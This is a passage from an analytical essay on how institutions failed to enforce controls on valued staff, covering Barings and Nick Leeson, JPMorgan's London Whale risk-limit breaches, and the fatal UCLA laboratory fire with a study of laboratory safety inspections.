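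Senior managers in London did no better. The auditors had asked for a suitably experienced person to run the back office, and the managers replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. None of them checked whether the Singapore office had made the changes. They later asked an executive, Gerald Ashley, to go to Singapore and supervise the back office, but he declined. James Bax, the head of the Singapore office, didn't accept that someone else should handle settlements until early February 1995, three weeks before the bank collapsed.

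Barings did not enforce the auditors' finding. The auditors could make recommendations but could not stop anything, and they relied on a busy director's assurance that the work was almost done. Barings could have given Leeson's cheque-signing powers to someone else on the day the report arrived, without hiring anyone or accusing him of anything.

### Cash, letters and a missing $83 million

Leeson could invent profits, but he needed real cash for margin, the money a futures exchange requires to cover positions that are losing value. Most of it came from London. From November 1994, his office usually asked for a round sum in dollars, half for clients' positions and half for the bank's own. Genuine client and bank positions would almost never need equal amounts day after day.

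Several people in London noticed that something was wrong. David Hughes, who managed the treasury department, recalled saying, "this cannot be right". Brenda Granger, who managed futures settlements, joked about sending "somebody's mother" to run the Singapore department because Leeson was so busy. The group treasurer, Tony Hawes, distrusted the figures but blamed poor book-keeping. They could treat bad paperwork as a side effect of a busy, profitable office, and London kept sending money. In February 1995 a settlements clerk, Tony Railton, discovered that Singapore staff started with the total they needed and made up a breakdown to match.

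Managers higher up generally believed that the bank was lending the money to clients who would soon repay it. Clarke told Parliament that Barings had apparently lent clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and that the credit committee had never formally reviewed the loans. Barings' London office also had software that could have calculated the margin required for Leeson's declared positions.

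Hawes tried to find out more. Gleeson and Eisenhammer (1995), in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank*, reported that Hawes was due to question Leeson in Singapore in October 1994, but that Leeson arranged at the last minute to be in London. When Hawes later insisted on a full reconciliation of the client loans, managers gave the task to Jones and Leeson. The unreconciled amount rose from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million by 24 February 1995.

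The exchange's warning was more specific. Early in January 1995 SIMEX officials asked about a margin shortfall in account 88888 while Leeson was away, and nobody else could explain it. (Banks later adopted compulsory leave for traders, which uses such absences as a check.) On 11 January SIMEX's head of audit and compliance followed up with a letter. He put the shortfall at about $116 million and suggested that Barings was breaking exchange rules by financing a customer's margin. Eisenhammer (1995) reports in *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* that the letter went to Jones. Jones now had the secret account's number in writing, more than six weeks before the collapse. He sent no copy to the operational heads in London and let Leeson draft the reply.

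On 8 February Hawes and a colleague met SIMEX officials, who were worried about the size of Barings' positions. The two men assured them that the bank had enough credit to meet its obligations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barings Brass Apparently Knew of Risky Investments* (1995). Barings' managers in London were calm because they believed that opposite trades in Osaka offset every Singapore position. For the same reason, they had dismissed a query in late January from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks.

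The third warning came from the external auditors, Coopers & Lybrand. Early in 1995 they found that an American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, apparently owed the Singapore office about $83 million. Leeson had invented the debt to cover the year-end shortfall in account 88888, and he showed the auditors a forged confirmation. Two explanations circulated inside Barings. One was that Leeson had arranged a private options deal, which he had no authority to do. The other was that someone had paid the wrong firm, which would mean the back office had lost track of $83 million.

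Either story warranted an investigation. Norris, Bax and the group finance director, Geoffrey Broadhurst, all knew of the auditors' concern. But the central risk committee dismissed the matter on 8 February as an "operational error", and the management committee heard the same explanation five days later.

Acting on the audit in the autumn would have greatly reduced the final loss, three-quarters of which came in 1995. It is less certain that the bank could still have survived at the end of 1994. The Independent thought it could have, though with public humiliation. Eisenhammer, however, reported evidence that paper losses on Leeson's options had already made the bank technically bankrupt.

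### Deference or confusion

Barings gave Leeson both jobs in 1992, before he had reported any profits, so his success can't explain why he had them. That March, Bax warned in a memo that the bank was "in danger of setting up a structure which subsequently proves disastrous". The arrangement wasn't a special favour either. According to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, the judge in the creditors' case found that small brokers in Singapore usually had one person running both offices. In 1992 the subsidiary only carried out orders for the rest of the group and its clients. The double role became much more dangerous in 1993, when Leeson began trading with the bank's own money, but Barings didn't change it.

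Leeson had local managers in Singapore and product managers elsewhere, and there is ample evidence of confusion about who was responsible for him. Bax and Jones both told the inquiry that they hadn't felt operationally responsible for him. Walz thought Fernando Gueler in Tokyo was watching Leeson's daily trading, while Gueler said Ron Baker had told him in October 1994 that Leeson would report to London. Clarke said that nobody had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities during the whole of 1994. A disciplinary tribunal later held that Jones, as a director, had been ultimately responsible for the subsidiary's controls (Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002)).

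Mr Justice Parker disqualified Tuckey, Ron Baker and the head of settlements, Anthony Gamby, from being company directors for between four and six years. He found them seriously incompetent because they had failed to understand switching and keep informed about it, according to the University of Zurich's *Directors’ Duties*. Singapore's inspectors blamed "institutional incompetence", as the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse* reported. But they called it "implausible" that senior managers had believed very good returns were possible at little or no risk (The Independent).

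There is less evidence for deference. Besides the audit's remarks about keeping Leeson, Shale's account in the magazine *Euromoney* describes how his 1993 profits raised his standing and protected him from interference. A source told the South China Morning Post that the Tokyo office had become uneasy as his trading volumes rose sharply and had asked London to take over. Supervision then passed to a part of the bank with much less experience of what he traded. Tokyo's unease doesn't look like admiration, but the handover still left Leeson with no one willing to confront him.

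The official report's main findings, as Clarke summarized them, were that Leeson had concealed unauthorized trading and that failed controls and managerial confusion had kept the bank from noticing. They did not include special treatment for a star, so the report gives more support to confusion as the explanation. Leeson's reputation probably did help his double role survive 1994, when the profits made him seem costly to lose and gave senior people a reason not to probe. But that reputation depended on their not understanding arbitrage, since a manager who did would have distrusted the profits. The audit is the only document in which someone at Barings plainly weighed Leeson's value against a control, and the auditors still recommended the control.

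## JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, 2012

Leeson hid his secret account from London, but managers at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, knew in January 2012 that its Chief Investment Office had exceeded its risk limit. Notices of the breach went as high as the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The bank raised one limit for a few days and then adopted a new way of measuring risk, which halved the unit's reported risk and ended the breach without any cut in its positions. By the end of the year, the unit's trades had lost at least $6.2 billion.

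A task force of the bank's own executives, led by Michael Cavanagh, published a 129-page review of the case in January 2013. In March, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which draws on internal emails and recorded phone calls. The title refers to Bruno Iksil, a trader in the unit whom other traders had nicknamed the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, suggested that the bank's executives had gone easy on their boss, Dimon, since they described their views of him as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". That is a fair reason to discount what they wrote about Dimon, but it matters less for their account of the limits, which is unflattering to the bank and largely agrees with the Senate's.

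### A hedge that made money

The Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion by 2012. Most of the money went into high-quality bonds. A small team in London also traded credit swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a regular fee and receives compensation if a borrower defaults. The bank described this portfolio as a hedge that would pay out if a recession hurt its loans and bonds.

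The hedge made money as well as offsetting losses elsewhere. Iksil became its chief trader in 2007, and the hedge earned about $2.5 billion in the five years to 2011, according to Financial Advisor, a trade magazine. A single bet brought in roughly $400 million in late 2011, when the parent of American Airlines went bankrupt.

Ina Drew, who ran the unit, reported directly to Dimon, the chief executive. In 2010 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the bank's regulators, asked for more formal documentation of how the unit invested. Drew objected, offering Dimon's confidence in her as a substitute for a control. An OCC email in the Senate report records her argument that Dimon and other executives fully understood the unit's decisions, so there was "little need for more limits, controls, or reports".

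The Chief Investment Office got lighter oversight than the investment bank, the division that traded with clients. The task force found that the unit's risk committee met only three times in 2011 and that all its regular attendees came from the unit. The investment bank had detailed limits for particular kinds of trading, while the Chief Investment Office had limits for the unit as a whole but none specific to the swaps. The unit had no chief risk officer of its own until January 2012, and the man who then took the job had little experience of risk management.

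The task force attributed this mostly to complacency. The unit had no outside clients and held mainly safe assets, so senior managers did not think it needed the controls of a trading business. That explanation is plausible for the bonds but weaker for the swaps. An unnamed person told Treasury & Risk (2012) that since at least 2010 the amount Iksil might lose in a day had typically been $30 million to $40 million and had sometimes exceeded $60 million, about the same as the figure for the entire investment bank, which had 26,000 employees. If that is right, the bank's own risk figures were already inconsistent with the view that the office was conservative.

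### Value-at-risk

The figures that Treasury & Risk reported are values-at-risk (VaR). JPMorgan's limits used a one-day VaR at 95 per cent, which is the loss that a portfolio is not expected to exceed on 95 per cent of days.

Suppose an analyst takes today's portfolio and works out what it would have gained or lost on each of the past 100 trading days. The six worst results are losses of $30 million, $22 million, $17 million, $14 million, $12 million and $10 million. The portfolio lost no more than $10 million on 95 of the 100 days, so its 95 per cent VaR is $10 million.

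VaR has a well-known weakness: it leaves out how bad the other five days are. If the worst loss had been $300 million instead of $30 million, the VaR would still be $10 million. VaR also depends on the model that turns past price movements into gains and losses on today's portfolio. For shares, this is simple multiplication. For Iksil's swaps, some of which covered only a slice of the losses on a group of companies, an analyst had to make many assumptions about how prices would move together.

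VaR rises roughly in line with the size of the positions, so a trader who doubles every position doubles the VaR. A new model that halves a portfolio's VaR therefore has the same effect as doubling the limit, because the trader can hold twice as much before anyone receives a notice.

### How the January breach ended

In December 2011 senior managers had told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. The obvious way to do so was to sell some of the swaps, but that would have been expensive. The traders instead added new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones, and the portfolio grew. Its net size had been $51 billion at the end of 2011. By the end of March 2012 it was $157 billion. (These sums are the amounts of debt that the contracts covered, which are much larger than what the bank could expect to lose.)

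In mid-January the unit went over its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days in a row. The bank's chief risk officer, John Hogan, asked Dimon to approve a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million, and Dimon agreed by email. Hogan told him in the request that a new model for the unit was on its way.

The model came into use at the end of January. The unit's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, back under its limit. An internal email had predicted that the limit problems would end once the new method took effect.

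JPMorgan changed the limit twice in a month, first by raising the threshold and then by replacing the model used to measure risk. The first change was more open, because it had an expiry date and left a document in which the chief executive accepted more risk. The second looked like a technical improvement. The February reports showed the unit comfortably within its limit, with no sign that it would still have been in breach under the old model.

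In April the bank told investors that the unit's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million, but did not mention that it had changed the model. In May it went back to the old model and reported an average of $129 million for the same quarter.

### The case for the new model

The traders said that the old model was too conservative. Such a claim can be true, and the standard way to check it is back-testing, which compares the model's estimates with actual losses. Losses should exceed a 95 per cent VaR on about one trading day in 20, or 12 or 13 days a year. If they exceed it only once or twice a year, the model probably overstates the risk and the bank has good reason to replace it. Regardless of the breach, JPMorgan needed better models because new international capital rules were about to require them. Work on the replacement had begun in 2011, so the bank did not invent it in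 January to get the unit out of trouble.

The way the bank tested and introduced the model was much harder to defend. The analyst who built it, in the unit's London office, had never developed a VaR model before and, according to the task force, had too little support. The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next.

One spreadsheet contained an error that made markets look calmer than they were. The analyst meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every movement appeared half as large as it should have. The task force could not establish when the error was introduced or how much of the fall in VaR it caused.

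JPMorgan required a Model Review Group, separate from the Chief Investment Office, to approve any new model. The reviewers noticed that the spreadsheets were "error prone" and asked for an automated version, but they approved the model based on a plan to build one, which the unit never completed. They required only limited back-testing. The task force found that people in the unit had pressed the reviewers to hurry because of the breach, and that this pressure may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

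The formal separation of duties was sound, since the traders could not approve their own model. But the traders' side of the unit supplied the model, ran it and decided how urgent the review was, while the reviewers had to judge it when the unit was over its limit and approval would end the breach. The reviewers could have let the unit use the new model for information only and kept the old one for enforcing the limit. The bank would then have had two figures, one twice the other, and a reason to find out why they differed before letting the traders add positions. The same precaution would suit AI developers when they revise the tests in their safety frameworks.

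Later losses were evidence against the claim that the old model had been too conservative. On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million, some six times the VaR that the new model had given in January. That loss alone does not prove the new model wrong, because a 95 per cent VaR sets no limit on losses on the worst 5 per cent of days, and the portfolio had grown since January. But the task force concluded that the model as implemented had understated the risk, and the bank stopped using it.

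### More than 330 breaches

Five kinds of limit or advisory threshold, including VaR, applied to the unit. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches between 1 January and 30 April 2012. There were fewer separate events than breaches, because a unit that stays over a limit for a month produces a new breach each day, but each breach was an occasion for managers to act.

Traders, risk staff and managers routinely received the notices. According to the subcommittee, they largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. One measure was how much the portfolio would gain or lose if the cost of insuring against default moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. By mid-April the unit was over that limit by more than 1,000 per cent. Its risk managers argued that the measure was out of date and misleading for such a complicated portfolio. They may have been right, but the bank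 still spent months enforcing neither the old limit nor a better one. The breaches were findings that nobody enforced, much like the audit recommendations at Barings, though here the system produced them daily.

The bank also calculated a Comprehensive Risk Measure for its capital requirements, and the result was far more alarming. In late February, the bank used it to estimate that the swaps could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Peter Weiland, the unit's senior market-risk officer, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage", partly because they were so much higher than earlier ones.

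The bank went on to lose almost exactly that amount, and the subcommittee emphasized the match. The match was partly luck. The measure gave the loss that the portfolio should exceed in only one year out of a thousand, not a forecast of a $6.3 billion loss, so even an accurate model would very rarely have come so close. Weiland's suspicion of a sudden jump was also reasonable, but the positions were growing very fast, an obvious explanation that he could have checked.

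The bank accepted a surprisingly low risk estimate more readily than a surprisingly high one. Reviewers quickly approved a new model that halved the unit's estimated risk, despite the faults they had found in it. When another model showed the risk soaring, a risk manager assumed that the model was wrong.

### The losses and the penalties

As the losses grew, the traders also changed how they valued the portfolio. Swaps like these have a range of prices, between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, rather than a single market price. The team had usually recorded the midpoint, but from late January it increasingly chose prices at the end of the range that made the losses look smaller. By 16 March, according to a spreadsheet kept by the junior trader Julien Grout, the difference from valuing at the midpoint had reached $432 million. In a recorded call that day, Iksil told Grout that the practice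 was becoming "idiotic". If the traders were hiding losses, this was a concealed breach on top of the open ones, but it came after the January change of model and so cannot explain that change.

Drew ordered the team to stop trading on 23 March. Newspapers reported on the Whale's positions in early April, and on 13 April Dimon dismissed the matter as a "tempest in a teapot". He announced a $2 billion loss four weeks later. In July the bank lowered its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because the recorded calls had cast doubt on the traders' valuations.

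In January 2013 JPMorgan Chase agreed to orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC that required it to repair its controls. Financial Advisor reported that the board halved Dimon's pay for 2012. In September the bank agreed to pay $920 million in fines to four regulators in the United States and Britain. *The Whale’s tale* (Krasnove and Serwer, 2013) reports that figure alongside the $6.2 billion loss. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission added $100 million in October, bringing the total to about $1.02 billion. In its settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the bank admitted that it had broken securities law.

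### Who knew and who decided

Managers and traders gave incompatible accounts of who was to blame. The task force said the unit had devised a poor strategy, carried it out badly and failed to tell senior management how serious things were. It was milder on Dimon, finding that he "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", according to the magazine CFO. Drew told the subcommittee that some of the London team had hidden important information from her. The senators rejected the idea that the trouble was confined to London and accused the bank of misinforming investors and regulators.

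Iksil did not speak publicly until February 2016, when he sent a letter to several news organizations. In the letter, quoted in Banking Day's *Foreign news*, he wrote that his job had been to carry out a strategy "initiated, approved, mandated and monitored" by the unit's senior management. Jameson (2016) reported in *Bruno Iksil* that Iksil blamed his superiors for the loss. Iksil also said he had repeatedly warned them in 2011 and early 2012.

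Emails from the time support part of this. International Business Times UK's *JPMorgan's 'London Whale' Boss to Testify As Senate Report Highlights Unheeded Warnings* reported that messages the Senate released in 2013 made him look more sympathetic. On 30 January 2012, just as the new model was bringing the unit back under its limit, he wrote to his manager, Javier Martin-Artajo, that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". That message is better evidence than the letter because he wrote it before the large losses, when he had no reputation to repair. It doesn't establish what he said in 2011, and he was not a bystander, since he went on trading and took part in the valuations he complained about.

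The courts never settled the dispute over the valuations. Prosecutors charged Martin-Artajo and Grout in 2013 with conspiracy, wire fraud and other crimes, and Iksil agreed to testify against them, as Risk.net's *"London Whale" will testify against colleagues* reported. Both denied wrongdoing. In July 2017 the prosecutors dropped the charges, saying that Iksil's more recent statements and writings made them doubt they could rely on his testimony.

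Emails and risk reports establish the main facts about the limits without relying on Iksil's word. Dimon approved the higher bank-wide limit, the new model halved the unit's risk figure while its positions stayed in place, and notices of later breaches reached people who could have ordered the traders to sell. The motive for the new model is less clear. Work on it began before the breach, but the breach plainly hurried its approval. No document shows a manager excusing Iksil from a limit because he was too valuable to restrain. His protection came from the standing of his unit, which had made money for years, answered directly to the chief executive and had persuaded the bank that its risks were small.

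## Professors and safety inspections in university laboratories

Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), died in January 2009 from burns she suffered in a chemistry laboratory fire. She had not been wearing a lab coat. Two months before the fire, university inspectors had reported that people in the laboratory were working without lab coats. Their report went to the professor in charge, Patrick Harran, and to people above him, as the notices of breached limits did at JPMorgan, but nobody made him act on it.

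### The inspection before the fire

Harran had risen unusually fast. According to *Death in the Lab* (Benderly, 2015), he won tenure at a Texas medical school in five years and an endowed chair within eight. When he moved to UCLA in July 2008, the university provided $3.2 million to get his research going. Sangji, a recent chemistry graduate, began working for him that October to earn money for law school.

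Safety staff inspected the laboratory on 30 October and found more than a dozen deficiencies, including the missing lab coats and more than 10 gallons of flammable solvents outside the cabinets meant for them. According to *Deadly UCLA lab fire leaves haunting questions* (Christensen, 2009), the chemical safety officer, Michael Wheatley, sent the report to Harran, to the head of the department and to a top safety official, with a deadline of 5 December.

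*Learning From UCLA* (Kemsley, 2009) reconstructs what happened next from public records. On 5 November Wheatley noted that the laboratory had fixed some problems on the spot and asked Harran for a meeting about the report. A week later Harran asked whether the meeting could wait until his group moved into its permanent rooms, because the temporary ones were overcrowded and disorganized. Wheatley replied that this "should be no problem". The group did not move until early January, after the fire.

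Harran's reason applied to only some of the findings, because crowded rooms make it harder to store solvents properly but don't prevent people from wearing lab coats. Wheatley could have agreed to wait on the storage and still insisted on the coats. He had agreed only to postpone a meeting, but the deadline then passed without anyone checking.

On 29 December Sangji was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites on contact with air, into a plastic syringe. The plunger came out of the barrel, the liquid ignited, and the fire spread to her synthetic sweater. The manufacturer recommended a syringe at least twice as large as the amount to be transferred. She was drawing about 50 millilitres at a time into one that held 60. She had learned the procedure from a more senior researcher in Harran's group, who told state investigators he didn't believe he had ever read the manufacturer's instructions,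 according to extracts in Monforton (2012). She had started too late in the term for UCLA's general safety class and would have taken it in January.

A lab coat might not have saved Sangji. A safety expert told Christensen that even a burning cotton coat would have come off much more easily than the sweater she was wearing, but Sangji also ran away from the emergency shower. The uncorrected finding is therefore better evidence of how UCLA enforced its rules than of why she died.

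The emails contain no sign that Wheatley gave way because Harran was famous. UCLA was lax in other ways too. In November 2007 a graduate student was seriously injured in a similar accident, which the university failed to report to state regulators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*. Any professor might have received the same friendly reply, and we can't tell from a single case whether Harran was favoured as a star or whether nobody enforced the rule on professors at all.

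### The charges and the fellowship

In May 2009 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, fined UCLA $31,875, partly for leaving the October findings uncorrected. That December the agency's criminal investigator, Brian Baudendistel, recommended charging Harran with involuntary manslaughter, writing that he had "simply disregarded the open and obvious dangers". According to the Daily Bruin (2012), Baudendistel also wrote that UCLA had "wholly neglected its legal obligations" by repeatedly failing to fix earlier safety problems.

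Harran and the university maintained that Sangji was an experienced chemist who had trained for the experiment and chosen not to wear protective gear. Her previous employer disputed her experience, saying it had supervised her closely and never given her chemicals that ignite in air. She may well have chosen to work without a coat, but Baudendistel found that most people in the laboratory also worked without one, and the inspectors had told Harran to change that.

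Prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing body, the Regents, in December 2011 with three felonies each for wilfully violating safety standards, and later added a fourth count against Harran. The Los Angeles Times' *Felony charges filed against UC and a UCLA chemistry professor* reported that a former head of the American Chemical Society's safety division thought these were the first criminal charges over an academic laboratory accident. The Regents settled in July 2012, accepting responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, promising a safety programme in chemistry laboratories on all ten campuses and endowing a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name.

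Harran made his own agreement in June 2014, without pleading guilty. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that prosecutors had agreed to drop the charges after five years if he taught summer chemistry courses, did 800 hours of service in UCLA's hospitals and paid $10,000 to a burn centre. A judge dismissed the case on 6 September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objections, according to Chemistry World's *Criminal charges dismissed early against UCLA's Patrick Harran*. No court decided whether the head of a university laboratory is personally responsible for the safety of the people who work there.

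UCLA spent nearly $4.5 million on Harran's defence, about 140 times what Cal/OSHA had fined it over Sangji's death. An employer facing charges over the same events has ordinary legal reasons to defend its employee, so the spending doesn't prove favouritism.

In November 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science announced that it had nominated Harran as a fellow, an honour for contributions to science. Sangji's brother and sister wrote to object. Chemistry World's *Society reverses nomination of UCLA’s Harran as fellow* reported that the association's chemistry section reconsidered the nomination after members of the reviewing committee learned about Sangji's death, and voted in December to withdraw it. The reviewers had apparently judged his chemistry without asking about his safety record.

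### Inspection records from 236 laboratories

Macchiarini, Leeson, the London Whale and Harran were all investigated because something went badly wrong. These cases can't show whether valued people break safety rules more often than their colleagues, since nobody investigates the colleagues. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) uses records on both groups, from inspections of 236 laboratories at an unnamed major research university in the eastern United States between 2006 and 2010.

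Safety staff inspected each laboratory twice a year, then sent the findings to the professor in charge with instructions to fix the problems. The same team always inspected a given laboratory, and every team used the same protocol, so a change of inspector can't explain a change in the results. The inspectors recorded 5,057 violations, about 6.6 a year for the average laboratory. These ranged from untidiness to faulty fume hoods and mismanaged chemical waste, and all counted equally.

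Basbug and colleagues measured a professor's status by tenure, which 182 of the 236 professors had, and power by the research money the professor controlled each year. Laboratories run by tenured professors had about 2.3 more violations a year than those run by untenured professors. The gap grew to 2.9 after adjustments for department, laboratory size, number of publications and the professor's background.

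The gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for funding. The estimate for tenure became slightly negative and was no longer statistically significant. Funding did predict violations, and a doubling of a laboratory's funding was associated with slightly under half an additional violation per year.

Basbug and colleagues still count their hypothesis about tenure as confirmed. Tenured professors did have more violations, but this seems to be largely because they had more money, although tenure and money go together too often for the model to separate their effects cleanly. The distinction matters because tenure mainly protects a professor from dismissal, whereas a large grant makes the university depend on the professor. The results fit an explanation based on this dependence better than one based on job security.

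The largest differences appeared among the best-funded laboratories. The table compares a laboratory's years in each funding band with its years below the median.

| Funding band, by its lower end | Extra violations per year | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 1.4 | Not significant |
| 75th percentile | 3.2 | Significant at the 5 per cent level |
| 90th percentile | 3.2 | Marginal |
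| 95th percentile | 5.6 | Significant at the 1 per cent level |

An extra 5.6 violations is a lot when the overall average is 6.6. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.5 to 9.7.

These figures come from a fixed-effects model, which compares each laboratory with itself in other years. Suppose a laboratory has four violations in a year when its funding is below the median, and nine after a big grant lifts it into the top 5 per cent. The model uses the increase of five. If this laboratory was always messier than the one next door, that difference is present in both years and cancels out. However, only laboratories that changed funding bands contribute to the estimate. Few are likely to have climbed from the bottom half to the top 5 per cent within five years, so the figure for the top band probably depends heavily on smaller moves between bands.

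Basbug and colleagues found a weaker result when they ran the same kind of comparison using the amount of funding instead of funding bands. Violations rose with a laboratory's funding, but the effect was only marginally significant. If funding had no effect, chance alone would produce a relationship this strong between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. They treat this as confirmation too, though it is only suggestive. Both results could be right if the effect is concentrated in the very best-funded laboratories, but a few unusual laboratories could also produce the same pattern.

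### More money or more hazardous work

A rich laboratory may do more dangerous work. It can buy more chemicals and run more experiments, which gives an inspector more to find. An inspector who checks ten fume hoods in one laboratory and two in another has five times as many chances to find a faulty one in the first, even if both professors are equally careful.

Basbug and colleagues partly ruled this out. When they compared laboratories, they adjusted for headcount, department and publications, which they used as a proxy for the amount of work. For 55 professors they could also adjust for how often other researchers cited their papers, and funding still predicted violations. Headcount or discipline alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

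None of these controls measures how dangerous a laboratory's work is. Two chemists in the same department may each publish eight papers a year, one by running simulations and the other by handling liquids that catch fire in air. Comparing a laboratory with itself over time solves this problem only if its work stays the same, and a large grant often changes the work by paying for new staff, rooms and experiments. The fixed-effects models adjusted for publications and the calendar year but not for the number of people in the laboratory. Some of the 5.6 extra violations could therefore come from laboratories that grew after they won grants.

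The recorded gap could also be too small, because an inspector who is wary of a powerful professor may write down less.

A better measure would have been the share of violations still uncorrected at the next inspection. A hazardous laboratory with a responsive professor would have many new violations but few old ones. Although extra hazard can explain why inspectors found more violations, it can't explain why a professor left the same one uncorrected for years, since dangerous work makes correction more urgent.

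### Deny, dispute, delegate

Basbug and colleagues used 105 interviews with safety staff to learn how professors reacted to the findings, which the inspection records don't show. Some interviews were from the inspection years, and others were from 2017 to 2019, after the researchers had found the pattern in the data. They sorted the professors' ways of avoiding action into three types.

Some professors denied that the safety rules had anything to do with them. Inspectors had reported the same problems for several years in the worst laboratory one coordinator dealt with. The professor eventually explained that he had kept getting the findings but "didn't think they were important".

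Others accepted that the rules applied but disputed the finding, saying there wasn't that much waste in the containers or that this experiment didn't need lab coats. One professor sent an inspector a long and rather vicious email insisting that the reported issues did not exist in his laboratory.

The remaining response was to delegate. The professor accepted both the rule and the finding, but left a student or laboratory manager to fix the problem and took no further part. This fails when the person given the job can't make anyone else cooperate, though it can look like good management because anyone who runs a large laboratory has to delegate many things. One coordinator described going through the problems with a laboratory's safety representative, who might be a student or technician, and returning a few weeks later to find nothing done. The holder of a prestigious chair, whom another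 coordinator described as "sort of untouchable", had left safety to a manager who put the required training at the bottom of his list.

Basbug and colleagues did not observe the professors' reactions and relied on the inspectors' accounts of them. Some of the professors who disputed findings may have been right, and staff probably remember a rude email longer than a prompt repair. The later interviewers also knew what pattern they were trying to explain. The interviews are good evidence that these reactions occurred, but not of how common each one was. Basbug and colleagues stress that only a small share of the faculty ignored findings, even among those who received reports of violations.

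### Inspectors without rank

An inspector at this university could enter a laboratory, record a violation and report it, but only the professor could readily change how people worked there. The professor also outranked the inspector. One staff member recalled that when he emailed his findings to a professor under his own name, the professor got angry and wanted to know who he was to send such a thing when he wasn't on the faculty.

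The worst laboratory shows how much the standing of whoever reports a problem could matter. The coordinator had reported problems there for years with little effect. When the department's safety committee stepped in over the same problems, the professor began to ask questions and get more involved, though he still needed prodding afterwards. He may have responded because the committee could make more trouble for him rather than because he respected it more, but the coordinator had neither advantage.

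Basbug and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments on power to argue that powerful people concentrate on their own goals and overlook what seems peripheral. That may explain why a professor doesn't read a report, but not why the university let this continue.

Staff made up for their lack of rank by nagging, explaining the reasons for a rule, threatening to involve department heads or outside regulators, and sometimes fixing the problem themselves. Fixing the problem removes the hazard but teaches the professor that someone else will deal with it. When one department head kept failing to take his yearly online safety training, a coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he did it. He learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste. Basbug and colleagues present this as sensible adaptation for a few very resistant people. It got the training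 done, but it also gave the department head individual help because he had ignored a requirement.

After a laboratory had failed repeated inspections, the professor received formal letters asking for a cleanup and warning that inspectors would return in a few weeks. The third letter said that if problems remained, the university would have to close the laboratory until the professor corrected them, and would have to tell any federal agencies funding the research that work had stopped.

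Staff said the third letter always worked. But Basbug and colleagues searched the records and found that the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud.

The professors responded to the threat of a penalty that the university had never imposed. Closure would stop their research, and a notice to funders could endanger their money, so even a small chance of either may have been enough. Their response suggests they could have fixed the problems earlier. The first two letters carried no penalty, and students went on working with the hazards in the meantime. Nobody knows what would have happened if a professor had ignored the third letter. The university would have lost research and perhaps income by closing a well-funded laboratory, so its threat was least believable against well-funded professors, whose laboratories had the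 most violations.

### Negotiating the consequences

Some universities have had trouble even putting penalties in writing. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, followed a private university they call Eastern as it designed a new safety system. Inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency had recorded more than 3,000 violations there, nearly all minor. To settle the matter, Eastern agreed to specify who was responsible for safety and what would happen to people who didn't follow the procedures.

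The first draft set out the consequences of good and poor performance in two pages. The final framework was twelve pages long and took hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, a university lawyer, safety staff, and faculty and laboratory managers. Huising and Silbey found that the main differences were added qualifications, hedging language and guiding principles, and longer descriptions of who was responsible for what. They concluded that Eastern had tried to make professors accountable but had created a system that shielded them from consequences.

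The professors had a reasonable case for some discretion. Laboratories do very different work, and a rule written for a factory may make little sense in a lab where the experiment changes every week. But letting professors choose how to meet a safety standard is separate from letting them decide whether they face consequences for not meeting it. Eastern's negotiators had to settle both issues, and the people subject to the penalties helped write them.

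### What UCLA changed

After Sangji's death, UCLA gave its safety staff much of the enforcement power that Wheatley had lacked. In *Laboratory safety on campus*, Chancellor Gene Block announced that inspectors would return within 48 hours, instead of after 30 days, to check critical violations, and that deans would quickly hear about any that remained. A group could no longer put off correcting a missing lab coat until it moved into its permanent rooms. Safety staff could also shut a laboratory down. According to Kemsley, the professor then had to bring an improvement plan before a new safety committee to reopen it.

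UCLA also tried to improve understanding and trust between researchers and inspectors. In *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident*, Gibson, Schröder and Wayne (2014) admitted that many safety staff had understood little about the experiments they inspected, that researchers often didn't know the safety policies, and that the two groups mistrusted each other. As inspectors left, the university replaced them with people who had research backgrounds, several with doctorates. An inspector who understands the chemistry can respond when a professor claims an experiment doesn't require a lab coat.

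In 2010 staff began unannounced checks on protective equipment, and violations fell sharply within a year. Gibson and both colleagues worked at UCLA, and Gibson ran the safety office, so they were assessing their own university's programme. There were no equivalent checks before the fire, and the university changed its training, inspections and penalties at about the same time, so the improvement cannot be credited to the power to close laboratories in particular. Progress was also uneven at first. Cal/OSHA issued another $67,700 in fines for alleged violations after Sangji's death. Violations could also fall across the campus without the most resistant professors changing their behaviour, because the professors who ignored inspectors in the study by Basbug and colleagues were too few to affect an average much.

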